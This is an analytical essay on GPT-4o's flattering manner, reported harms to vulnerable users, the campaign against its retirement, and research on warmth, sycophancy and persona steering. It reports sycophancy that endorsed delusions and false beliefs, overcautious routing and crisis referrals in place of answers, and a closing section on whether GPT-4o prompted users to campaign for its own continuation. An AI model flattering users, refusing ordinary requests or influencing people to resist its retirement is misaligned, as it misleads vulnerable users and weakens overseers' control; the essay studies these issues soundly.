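The Human Line Project, a victim-support group, has compiled about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots and says most involve GPT-4o, according to To Vima. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died.

Such cases can show how a conversation went wrong, especially when a transcript survives. In one, ChatGPT convinced a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had discovered a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. But a collection of cases can't show how often this happens, or whether GPT-4o was worse than other models. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for over a year. If it handled 80% of chatbot conversations in some period, we would expect it to appear in about 80% of the cases even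 if it was no more dangerous than other models.

OpenAI and MIT ran a month-long study of 981 people in late 2024. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or lonely and unhappy people may have used it more.

Several teams using different methods have found good evidence that GPT-4o behaved worse than its successors with vulnerable users, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people it harmed.

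### What supporters say it did for them

Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April. He also credits it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in Cambridge, England, said her AI persona had made her more confident and comfortable.

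The #keep4o movement (2026) has collected more than 1,070 testimonials and surveyed 604 people about GPT-4o. It reports that 75% had more human connection because of the model and 1% had worse social outcomes. Among those who used it as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapist approved and none reported disapproval.

These figures are as selective as the Human Line Project's cases, since people hospitalised for delusions probably would not answer a campaign's survey. The campaign also overstates some of its evidence. It compares GPT-4o's benefit to that of antidepressants, but only a trial with a comparison group could support that claim. It cites Lai's study as proof of a "neurological" bereavement, although Lai analysed posts on X. Still, it would be unreasonable to dismiss what users say about their own lives while accepting every account of harm.

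The complaints about needless caution are more specific. In the survey, 79% of people who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said that OpenAI's safety routing had made it harder or impossible to use. The movement says that personal language was enough to trigger the router, even when nobody was in distress. OpenAI partly conceded the point when it promised fewer preachy replies. Other models are known to have the same fault. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding emotional remarks to medical questions lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering the question.

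Removing a model can also cause distress. Estrella cried when he learned that GPT-4o was going, and Lampret feared that its removal could lead to suicides, though her fear is not evidence that it did. Expressions of loss rose on the Replika and ChatGPT forums, which suggests that the changes upset people, but the posts can't show how long the distress lasted. If it faded within weeks, removing a harmful model might still have been better for users overall than keeping it for years.

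### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Supporters often said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, such as grief, panic attacks and a lonely teenager looking for a friend. Each scenario had ten scripted user messages, and each model went through it five times. An automated system scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on several qualities.

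| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. Crisis detection improved, and the gap was widest at some critical moments. When a 17-year-old began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o's average score fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that, under the scoring system, was best left to professionals. In the panic-attack scenario, it scored 7.64 for advice safety, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

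The paper suggests that users remember a model's best moments. GPT-4o was less consistent, so it may have produced more exceptionally moving replies as well as more serious failures. This is only a hypothesis, and GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more.

The study is weak evidence that users were wrong about the change. The instructions to all three models included "Be warm", which may have hidden differences in how they normally reply. Most scores were close to the maximum, so one model could hardly stand out. No human rated the replies, and the first author's company owns the scoring system. The study also used GPT-5-mini through the API, while most protesters were comparing GPT-4o with larger models in ChatGPT, where they had months of past conversations. This may explain why the study found that the newer model gave advice more freely, while users complained about refusals.

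The results on crises, where a kind-sounding reply can still miss that someone is in danger, are more convincing because they agree with the clinicians' comparison and the tests in ChatGPT.

### What happens when researchers make a model warmer

To Vima reports that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of comparisons in which users chose the answer they preferred. People like both kindness and being told they are right, so this training can increase warmth and sycophancy together. To test whether warmth alone causes problems, researchers have to change it and keep other things the same.

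Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They first released the work in 2025 and later published it in *Nature*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real chatbot conversations to sound warmer without changing the content. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and asked it questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

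The share of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who felt down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model gently corrected them, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed.

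Training can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept most of their general knowledge and mathematical ability, and they refused harmful requests about as often as before. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

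Shi and colleagues challenged this explanation in October 2026. They trained three small models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations and added a neutral version, which kept the original replies instead of making them warmer or colder. Training on the neutral version often did at least as much damage as training on the warm one. One model's score on a mathematics test fell by 27 points after neutral training and 23 after warm training. The researchers concluded that most of the damage came from the old chat data, which was a poor match for the tests.

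This is a useful correction, but it doesn't refute the original experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such damage in their cold models, which were much larger than those in the reply. The reply also contains some evidence that warm training itself does damage. Two of its three models lost more general knowledge after warm training than after neutral training. With training data that matched the tests better, most of the damage disappeared, but all three warm models still became less honest under pressure. One model's honesty score fell from 50% to 27%.

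The same study also trained models to vary their tone, using examples that were direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Honesty under pressure fell less with this mixture than with constant warmth, and in some cases rose. But the models that were always warm still scored higher on empathy in almost every comparison, and all the models remained highly sycophantic. At best, Llama avoided the sycophantic answer 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%.

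Other work also suggests that warmth makes sycophancy more likely but that the link can be weakened. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) trained models on warm, calming replies to confrontational users. These models stayed warm and resisted harmful requests better than models trained on ordinary warm replies. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 open models play more and less agreeable characters. The more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in many models, but some models showed no link or the reverse.

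### Adjusting one trait at a time

Adjusting a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply, can change its character more precisely than retraining. Researchers run the model on prompts that bring out a trait, such as flattery, and on others that don't, then subtract the second group's average activations from the first's. The result, called a persona vector, is a direction inside the model that corresponds to the trait. They then replace the activations *h* at some layer with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the persona vector. A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

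The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this works without retraining. Engineers can also add the vector during training. The model can then fit the examples with less of a shift in that direction, so it is less likely to pick up the unwanted trait.

Whether a lab could remove sycophancy this way and keep warmth depends partly on the angle between the sycophancy and warmth vectors. If both vectors have length 1 and the angle between them is *θ*, moving the model one unit away from sycophancy also moves it cos *θ* units away from warmth. At a right angle, cos *θ* is 0 and warmth stays the same. If cos *θ* is 0.5, the model loses half a unit of warmth.

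*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) measured such angles for related behaviours. The direction for flattering praise was nearly at right angles to the directions for agreeing with a user who is right and for agreeing with one who is wrong (cosines below 0.2). So a lab could, in principle, stop a model from giving in to false claims without changing its compliments. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that steering sharply reduced sycophantic agreement, while agreement with correct statements of hard fact stayed above 70%.

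Steering doesn't work equally well everywhere. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that sycophancy about facts and about opinions had separate directions in a Llama model but nearly the same one in a Gemma model. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports in its title that it found no usable direction for stopping models from giving in to pushback. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with ready-made vectors for a sceptic and a judge without introducing factual errors, but it checked only 16 facts. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that some pairs of traits interfere with each other, and argues that treating traits as independent sliders is misleading.

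Most of this research concerns different kinds of agreement and praise in fairly small models. It suggests that a model can be warm without being sycophantic, but it doesn't show that a company can achieve this reliably in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### Did OpenAI's warmer models work?

OpenAI's first attempt had mixed results. When it made GPT-5 warmer on 15 August 2025, its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. But in October it ran a harder automated test of mental health conversations, and the August version met its standards only 27% of the time. On emotional reliance, the figure was 50%. The retrained October model scored 92% and 97%. OpenAI did not publish scores for GPT-5 from before the change, so the warmer tone may not have caused the August version's failures, but they show that a test for sycophancy can miss other dangers.

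GPT-5.4, which came after several rounds of warmer updates, had more encouraging results. In Moore and colleagues' replayed conversations, it affirmed the user in 61.7% of the relevant replies, compared with 88.6% for GPT-4o, and almost never endorsed a delusion. So a model can be supportive fairly often without confirming false beliefs. But relationship behaviour, such as professing romantic feelings for the user, fell from 36% to 11%, so some users lost part of what they had loved.

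Those tests went through the API, so they didn't include ChatGPT's controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The controls probably work by adding instructions to the prompt, and instructions to be warm can make a model less accurate. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its score on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm only about emotional matters avoided this loss, but even with their best prompt, the model gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time. OpenAI could check its own controls by repeating the clinicians' comparison at the warmest and coolest settings.

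Warmer models and tone settings did not satisfy the most committed users. The #keep4o movement called GPT-5.1 colder and more "managed" than GPT-4o, and accused GPT-5.2 of hiding refusals behind false empathy. In the movement's survey, no respondent who relied on GPT-4o for accessibility said GPT-5.2 met the same needs. By February 2026, with the warmer options already available, more than 20,000 people had signed petitions over GPT-4o's retirement.

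Other users settled on GPT-5.1, and many more probably never noticed a difference. A friendlier tone could satisfy people who had mainly disliked how reserved GPT-5 was, but not those who wanted GPT-4o itself or valued its readiness to agree with them.

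## Why did OpenAI give way in 2025 and hold firm in 2026?

Most people who use ChatGPT never complain about it, but they still influence how it behaves. OpenAI measures which answers they prefer and whether they come back the next day, so users were putting pressure on the company long before anyone campaigned for GPT-4o.

### The update that users liked and then mocked

The sycophantic update of April 2025 was one of many candidates that OpenAI's engineers had trained in slightly different ways. They picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a version known inside the company as HH did best. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

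The doubts among OpenAI's testers came from its Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone. The team found HH too prone to prolong conversations and too extravagant in its praise. OpenAI wrote in its review that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the New York Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no pre-launch test that could have settled whether HH was sycophantic, although Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

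OpenAI released HH, a version of ChatGPT that its most vocal users hated. One of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI then restored GG, a version from late March.

The complaints succeeded only in part, because GG flattered people too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic and annoying. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Ridicule works better against flattery that looks absurd in a screenshot than against a chatbot that slowly persuades someone they have made a great discovery, because that person is often delighted and doesn't complain. In March, for example, Altman and other executives had received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had.

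An A/B test can easily miss such people. Suppose 10,000 users try a new version and seven of them are vulnerable to psychosis or mania. That is 0.07%, the share of weekly users in whom OpenAI later found possible signs of either. If the new version makes those seven worse, the average rating will barely change, and if it also keeps them talking for hours every day, the usage figures will improve slightly.

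After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

### How users' choices trained GPT-4o

HH was an extreme result of a method OpenAI had used for some time. The comparisons used to train GPT-4o came from ChatGPT, which asked users millions of times a day to choose between two answers. Engineers called the process LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". These details come from *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025).

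Even a slight preference can have a large effect in this kind of training. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, and users pick the more flattering one 55% of the time, though hardly any of them want a flatterer. Training rewards whatever the winning answers have in common, so over millions of comparisons the model becomes more flattering. So the people who later campaigned for GPT-4o were partly defending a manner that users' choices had created.

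According to people who worked on the model, early versions trained heavily on these choices were not much better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. The number of daily ChatGPT users also rose, an increase one of these people called a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that relying too much on users' preferences could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using those preferences for later updates.

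Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that when OpenAI began tracking usage closely in early 2023, the change was controversial because researchers cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success.

### The push for growth in late 2025

In spring 2025 OpenAI declared a "code orange", an internal emergency, over sycophancy. In October it declared another over growth. Turley told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Also in October, Altman promised a version more like GPT-4o and an adult mode.

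A growth target gives staff a reason to choose whichever version of a model people return to most, which is how HH was chosen. But staff can also meet the target without making the model more flattering, for instance by making it faster.

The pressure continued in November, when Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red" and put off work on advertising and autonomous agents so that OpenAI could improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Schechner and colleagues report that he wanted to improve it through "better use of user signals" and to put OpenAI at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. Executives also overruled employees who had asked for more time to work on GPT-5.2.

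Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, took this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if that meant more sycophancy. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted its training so that feedback could not become too influential. Outsiders can't check how much weight it gives each. Still, when researchers replayed real conversations, GPT-5.4, a later model, endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o, so the new push doesn't seem to have brought back that fault.

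### What GPT-4o's remaining users were worth

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that about 100,000 people used GPT-4o daily, based on OpenAI's figure of 0.1% of users and an estimated 100 million daily ChatGPT users. The cheapest plan that included GPT-4o cost $20 a month, or $240 a year. If all 100,000 had that plan, they paid OpenAI $24 million a year.

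The estimate of 100 million daily users is probably too low. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the number in the hundreds of millions, and OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in late February. The table repeats the calculation with larger numbers and compares each result with OpenAI's total revenue, which was running at $24 billion a year by mid-2026, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*.

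| Assumed daily users of ChatGPT | People choosing GPT-4o (0.1%) | Yearly payments at $20 a month | Share of $24 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100,000 | $24 million | 0.1% |
| 400 million | 400,000 | $96 million | 0.4% |
| 900 million | 900,000 | $216 million | 0.9% |

The last row is close to an upper limit, because many weekly users don't open ChatGPT every day. OpenAI would have lost these amounts only if all of these people had cancelled. If a fifth of them did, it lost between about $5 million and $43 million a year, less whatever it saved by no longer running the model in ChatGPT.

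In other ways the sum is too small. Some subscribers were on more expensive plans, and others used GPT-4o every week but not every day. The sum also leaves out bad publicity, which might put off new customers, and the benefit to a rival of gaining heavy users who had shown they would pay. These effects are hard to price, but the protest did no obvious damage to sales. OpenAI reported that January and February 2026 were on track to be its two best months ever for new subscribers. That figure excludes cancellations, and the cancellation rate was still a problem in April, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

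OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users, while 0.1% still chose GPT-4o. The company could have lost all of those GPT-4o users and replaced them with a fiftieth of the growth it was seeking.

OpenAI could not have done this calculation with any confidence in August 2025. GPT-4o had been the default, so OpenAI could not tell from usage figures who loved the model and who had never looked at the menu. It got that information by restoring GPT-4o for subscribers and watching who chose it. However, OpenAI's own decisions also kept the number who chose it low. It excluded free users and, as the Journal article in To Vima points out, made subscribers pick GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat.

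### August and February compared

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Everyone who used the default model, at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users | About 0.1% of users on any day, all on paid plans |
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Replacement | GPT-5, which many found cold and which was partly broken at launch | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth, already in wide use |
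| Lawsuits | None of the cases that a court later grouped together | 12 grouped cases, with at least one more outside the group |
| Reported worries inside OpenAI | Sycophancy and distressed users | The same, and difficulty containing GPT-4o's harms |

The number of people complaining probably mattered a great deal. In August 2025 the change affected people who used ChatGPT for everything from coding to companionship, and many of their complaints had nothing to do with GPT-4o's personality. OpenAI could address all these complaints by bringing the old models back. By February 2026 most of these people had moved on, and the rest wanted GPT-4o specifically, which OpenAI no longer wished to offer.

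The replacement model also made a difference. GPT-5 was new and faulty in August. By February, most users had been on a newer model for months. They may not have preferred it, since people tend to stay with a default, but OpenAI knew its service worked without GPT-4o.

Notice seems less important, since OpenAI postponed the retirement of Standard Voice even after giving 30 days' warning.

### Did the lawsuits force the decision?

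In late August 2025, about two weeks after GPT-4o's return, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Raine, a California teenager, had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before he took his own life that April. More families and former users later sued too. On 30 January 2026, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, a San Francisco judge heard a request to handle the cases together.

The Journal and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) both counted 13 lawsuits, but the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, covers 12. The judge left out a thirteenth because the court had no information that the lawyers had given proper notice of it. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, the plaintiffs' case is largely about GPT-4o itself, which they say is a defective product.

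Lawyers for the plaintiffs credit their lawsuits with pushing OpenAI to act. The timing gives their claim some support, but the hearing itself can't have forced the company to act. It concerned only how the courts should organise the cases, and OpenAI supported the request, while Raine's father and one other plaintiff opposed it.

Retiring GPT-4o also did nothing about the harms already alleged, but it could limit future claims. If OpenAI had kept offering the model and another user had come to harm, the company would have struggled to argue that it did not know the risk. OpenAI's legal exposure is uncertain because the law is unsettled. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists several open questions, including whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and whether its maker is protected by free-speech law or the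 law that shields websites from liability for other people's content. By March, OpenAI was telling investors that the lawsuits were among the top risks to its business. Even $216 million a year in subscriptions may have seemed small to the company compared with the risk of an unknown number of such claims.

OpenAI's public announcement did not mention harm. But in internal meetings, officials said they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm, according to people briefed on the decision who spoke to the Journal. These people were anonymous, and "partly" could mean a lot or a little. Still, the account is plausible, and the lawsuits gave OpenAI a reason to describe the retirement as routine. Under *Ault v. International Harvester*, a 1974 California Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs in strict liability cases can use a company's later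 safety change as evidence that its product was defective.

OpenAI was already worried about harm in August 2025, so worry alone can't explain why it gave way then and held firm in 2026. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, had told colleagues in June how his team was trying to protect vulnerable users, and the company had designed GPT-5 to be less agreeable, but it still restored GPT-4o. By the following February, it had more evidence, including its own comparison of the two models, and had been sued repeatedly.

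### Why two decisions can't isolate a cause

All five conditions in the table changed between August and February, and each change made it easier for OpenAI to hold firm. Any one of these changes, or any combination, could have been decisive, and we can't tell which from these two decisions alone. To find out, we would need cases in which only some of the conditions changed, such as a model with few users, a good replacement and no lawsuits.

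OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, though neither had a comparable reputation for harm. So OpenAI didn't need a lawsuit to retire an old model with few users, and it might have dropped GPT-4o at about the same time without the lawsuits. They could still have made it less willing to reconsider when people protested. The other two retirements met little resistance, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

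The August decision about GPT-4o also affected the February one. Restoring the model in August gave its users six months to try alternatives, which reduced the number who would miss it. It also gave OpenAI time to build warmer models, and by February the company knew what kind of protest to expect. OpenAI staff discussed beforehand how to announce the second retirement respectfully, because they knew some users would be upset. Had OpenAI refused to restore GPT-4o in August, it might not have held out as easily as it did in February.

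Competition might explain why OpenAI gave way in August 2025, but it fits the 2026 decision badly, because OpenAI was under more pressure from rivals in the winter of 2025–26 than it had been in August. It had also missed its target of 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* reports that Altman told staff shortly before GPT-4o's retirement that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, so the company may have felt more secure. But if OpenAI always gave in when it feared losing customers, it would probably have kept GPT-4o a little longer.

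OpenAI most likely held firm in 2026 because by then refusing would lose it only a small part of its revenue, its replacement models worked, and each further month of keeping GPT-4o could bring another lawsuit. If the court cases make internal documents public, it may become clearer which of these reasons mattered most.

### Adult mode

Adult mode is another test, because here users wanted OpenAI to loosen a restriction. In October 2025, when the company badly wanted growth, Altman promised to allow erotica for verified adults, which many users had asked for. If users' wishes and growth targets usually decide such matters at OpenAI, adult mode should have appeared.

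OpenAI moved the launch of sexual conversations in ChatGPT from December to the first quarter of 2026 and then, in late March, put it off indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on reporting by the Financial Times, describes objections from three groups. Some employees doubted that the feature suited the company's mission. Outside advisers feared that it would encourage unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

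OpenAI also had technical problems. It had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers trained them on material that included it, the models also described illegal acts that were hard to filter out. The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. If ChatGPT had 100 million users, 10 million of them under 18, and the system was equally unreliable for minors and adults, it would let a million minors into adult mode and shut out 9 million adults.

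The insiders who objected to adult mode had an advantage they lacked in the dispute over GPT-4o, because nobody had used adult mode yet. OpenAI could shelve it without taking away a companion or anything else people relied on, although supporters could still complain about a broken promise.

Even so, the episode doesn't show that OpenAI put safety ahead of money. The investors objected largely on commercial grounds and were more interested in business tools. In the same week, OpenAI also shut down Sora, its video app, which used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue. Adult mode may have been another side project that the company could no longer justify. As with GPT-4o in February, the cautious choice was also in OpenAI's commercial interest.

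Safety and user demand conflicted when OpenAI launched HH and when it restored GPT-4o, and both times the company did what users seemed to want. The best counterexample is that OpenAI kept routing sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o for months, although this annoyed paying customers during its push for growth. So the company could sometimes keep an unpopular safety measure, at least one that affected only some conversations and left the model available.

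OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on adult mode. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) also describes this pause as indefinite. Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and the existing restrictions still applied to adults who asked ChatGPT for erotica.

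## Could attached users keep an unsafe model in service?

OpenAI was already worried about vulnerable users when it restored GPT-4o in August 2025. Some writers see a wider danger in that decision, that a chatbot could become too well loved to remove. Their argument has five steps:

1. A lab trains a model partly on users' approval, so the model becomes pleasing, sometimes at the expense of truth or safety.
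2. Some users become attached to it.
3. When the lab tries to change or retire the model, those users defend it.
4. Their protest makes removal costly.
5. The lab keeps the model, and the harmful disposition stays in use.

Lock-in occurs when removing a model becomes too damaging or impossible. In published research, Naito comes closest to arguing that user attachment could cause this. He writes that attachment narrows the "governance window", the period in which companies and regulators can still change a model without a steep backlash, and that companies may keep old models longer than makes technical sense. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar progression from the flattering update of April 2025 to the campaign for GPT-4o.

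Attached users could keep an unsafe model in service even if the model doesn't want anything. Farmers plant sweet apples because people like them, without any planning by the trees. Similarly, users pick flattering answers, training makes those answers more common, and users defend the model they have grown attached to.

### Testing the argument

There is good evidence that training on approval can produce flattery. OpenAI admitted in its first explanation of the April update that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). But approval is only one of the signals a lab uses, and the lab can give it less weight.

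It is harder to show that GPT-4o's pleasing manner caused the attachment. The model was ChatGPT's default for more than a year, and people grow fond of things they use every day. Timing is some evidence that familiarity was not the whole cause. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) studied Reddit users who believed they had "awakened" a conscious character in a chatbot. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a surge that April, although GPT-4o had come out in May 2024. Lopez mainly suspects a 27 March update, and also considers a feature from 10 April that let ChatGPT remember past chats. However, most people attached to GPT-4o did not hold such beliefs.

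Users do defend models, but they may not be defending the features that make them unsafe. Many of GPT-4o's supporters wanted its writing style or the right to choose which model they used. A post on Google's developer forum, *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, makes a similar case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing a submission by the #Keep4o movement to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. A campaign to save a model therefore does not by itself show that the model is harmful.

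Naito's claim about cost is plausible, but he studied posts, not companies' accounts or decisions. Whether a lab keeps an unsafe model in service depends on whether the cost of retiring it rises or falls over time. Suppose retiring a model today would cost a lab $40 million in lost business, and that this figure falls by 10% a month as users move on. Waiting one month saves $4 million. If running the model costs $1 million a month, the lab saves money by waiting a little over a year, until the cost of retirement has fallen to about $10 million. But if new users keep becoming attached, retirement gets more expensive every month, and a lab that is unwilling to retire the model now will be even less willing later. The calculation also leaves out harm to users, which costs the lab nothing unless it leads to lawsuits, regulatory penalties or bad publicity.

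Even if a lab retires the old model, its successor could behave the same way. OpenAI made later models warmer partly to satisfy people who missed GPT-4o. However, GPT-5.4 rarely endorsed delusions when researchers replayed real conversations, so that fault mostly did not carry over. Another lab might give in by training its next model to please attached users the way the old one did. Outsiders would find this harder to notice than a restored model, because users would have no need to protest.

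### Did GPT-4o help to write its own defence?

Some people suspect that models encourage their own defence. Keeman and Keeman cite one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement. This might mean only that users ask the chatbot to draft a complaint, as they would any other letter. It would be more worrying if the chatbot suggested a campaign unprompted, and more worrying still if it did so to stay in service.

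The best-known report comes from roon, the OpenAI employee who later wished GPT-4o a quick death. In August 2025, roon described receiving "quite a few" private messages asking for the model's return, many of them "clearly written by 4o". Another user, kache, replied that the scary thing was that GPT-4o had not written them. Kellogg (2025) reproduces the exchange in *Bluesky Thread*.

Either of them could be right. People who talk to a chatbot for hours may pick up its phrasing, so style alone is weak proof of who wrote a message. And if GPT-4o did write the messages, the users may simply have asked it to. To know whether the model came up with the idea, we would need the conversations in which users decided to write. Naito's data can't show this, because he removed posts he suspected were AI-generated before his analysis.

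Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and described a common pattern among people who publish on a chatbot's behalf. A user announces that a persona has awakened, and soon the chatbot is writing most of the user's posts. Many of these users then share "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats, or "spores", which store a particular persona so it can continue elsewhere. Some campaign for AI rights. Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was somewhere between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. The vast majority had started with GPT-4o.

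Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it spreads itself and harms its user, and believes most of these personas qualify, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs. When GPT-4o returned to ChatGPT, Lopez at first thought the model had been lucky to stumble on such a successful tactic, but was later "not so sure it was luck anymore". The campaign's success can't show whether it was luck, because users could have organised in the same way without encouragement from the model.

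One reader commenting below the post asked what data supported the claim about most cases. Another suggested that people who believe a persona is conscious may be trying to help it, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism. A third argued that the impulse comes from the human, whose half-formed ideas the chatbot amplifies. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, an article based on the same research, the aim of Lopez's search was to see what AIs were manipulating people into doing. A search for manipulation will turn up the worst cases and can't show how common they are.

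In *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), the blogger nyx praises Lopez's cataloguing but disputes the idea that the persona is an agent with its own aims. If one model starts nearly all the cases, nyx argues, that is evidence of how its maker trained it. The personas' shared vocabulary doesn't show that they are independently reporting something real, because models learn from overlapping text and users pass prompts to one another. In most cases, nyx thinks, the user and the persona together produce a story that flatters both.

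*Persona Parasitology* offers a version of the theory in which a pattern of text and behaviour spreads, much like a chain letter, and the persona is only a symptom. This version doesn't require a scheming persona, since even a kind and sincere one could belong to a pattern that spreads well and does harm. The essay predicts that patterns which get people to post publicly will be more harmful than those that depend on a long private relationship, because a relationship lasts only while the user can function. It also predicts that distinct varieties will develop, and says that it would count against the theory if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026.

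GPT-4o probably drafted some of the appeals for its return, since many of the people appealing used it to write. It is unknown how often the model suggested making them. A lab could find out by giving several models the same scripted conversation, in which a user mentions that the model is about to be retired, and counting how often each one suggests starting a petition or cancelling a subscription. The test should include both upset and indifferent users, because a model that merely agrees with people would suggest a campaign mainly to the upset ones. The test would be worth repeating with later models. Lopez points out that they will "know it works", since accounts of the campaign are now in the text that labs may train on.

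### Delay, continued service and lock-in

| Outcome | What it means | How far GPT-4o went |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The lab retires the model later than it planned | Restoration kept the model in ChatGPT for about six months |
| Continued service at a cost | The lab keeps running the model and tries to limit the harm | OpenAI ran it for those six months while routing some conversations elsewhere, and was still offering older versions to developers in late 2026 |
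| Irreversible lock-in | Nobody can withdraw the model | This has not happened, but publishing the weights would cause it |

GPT-4o's users won a delay, but OpenAI made them less likely to gain more allies by keeping the model from free users and making it awkward to find. *kaiwilliams's shortform* lists four steps that a subscriber had to take to reach it, a design that kaiwilliams thought was meant to discourage use. If OpenAI had restored GPT-4o as the default, the model would have kept attracting people who had never thought about which model they were using.

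### Was anyone harmed during the delay?

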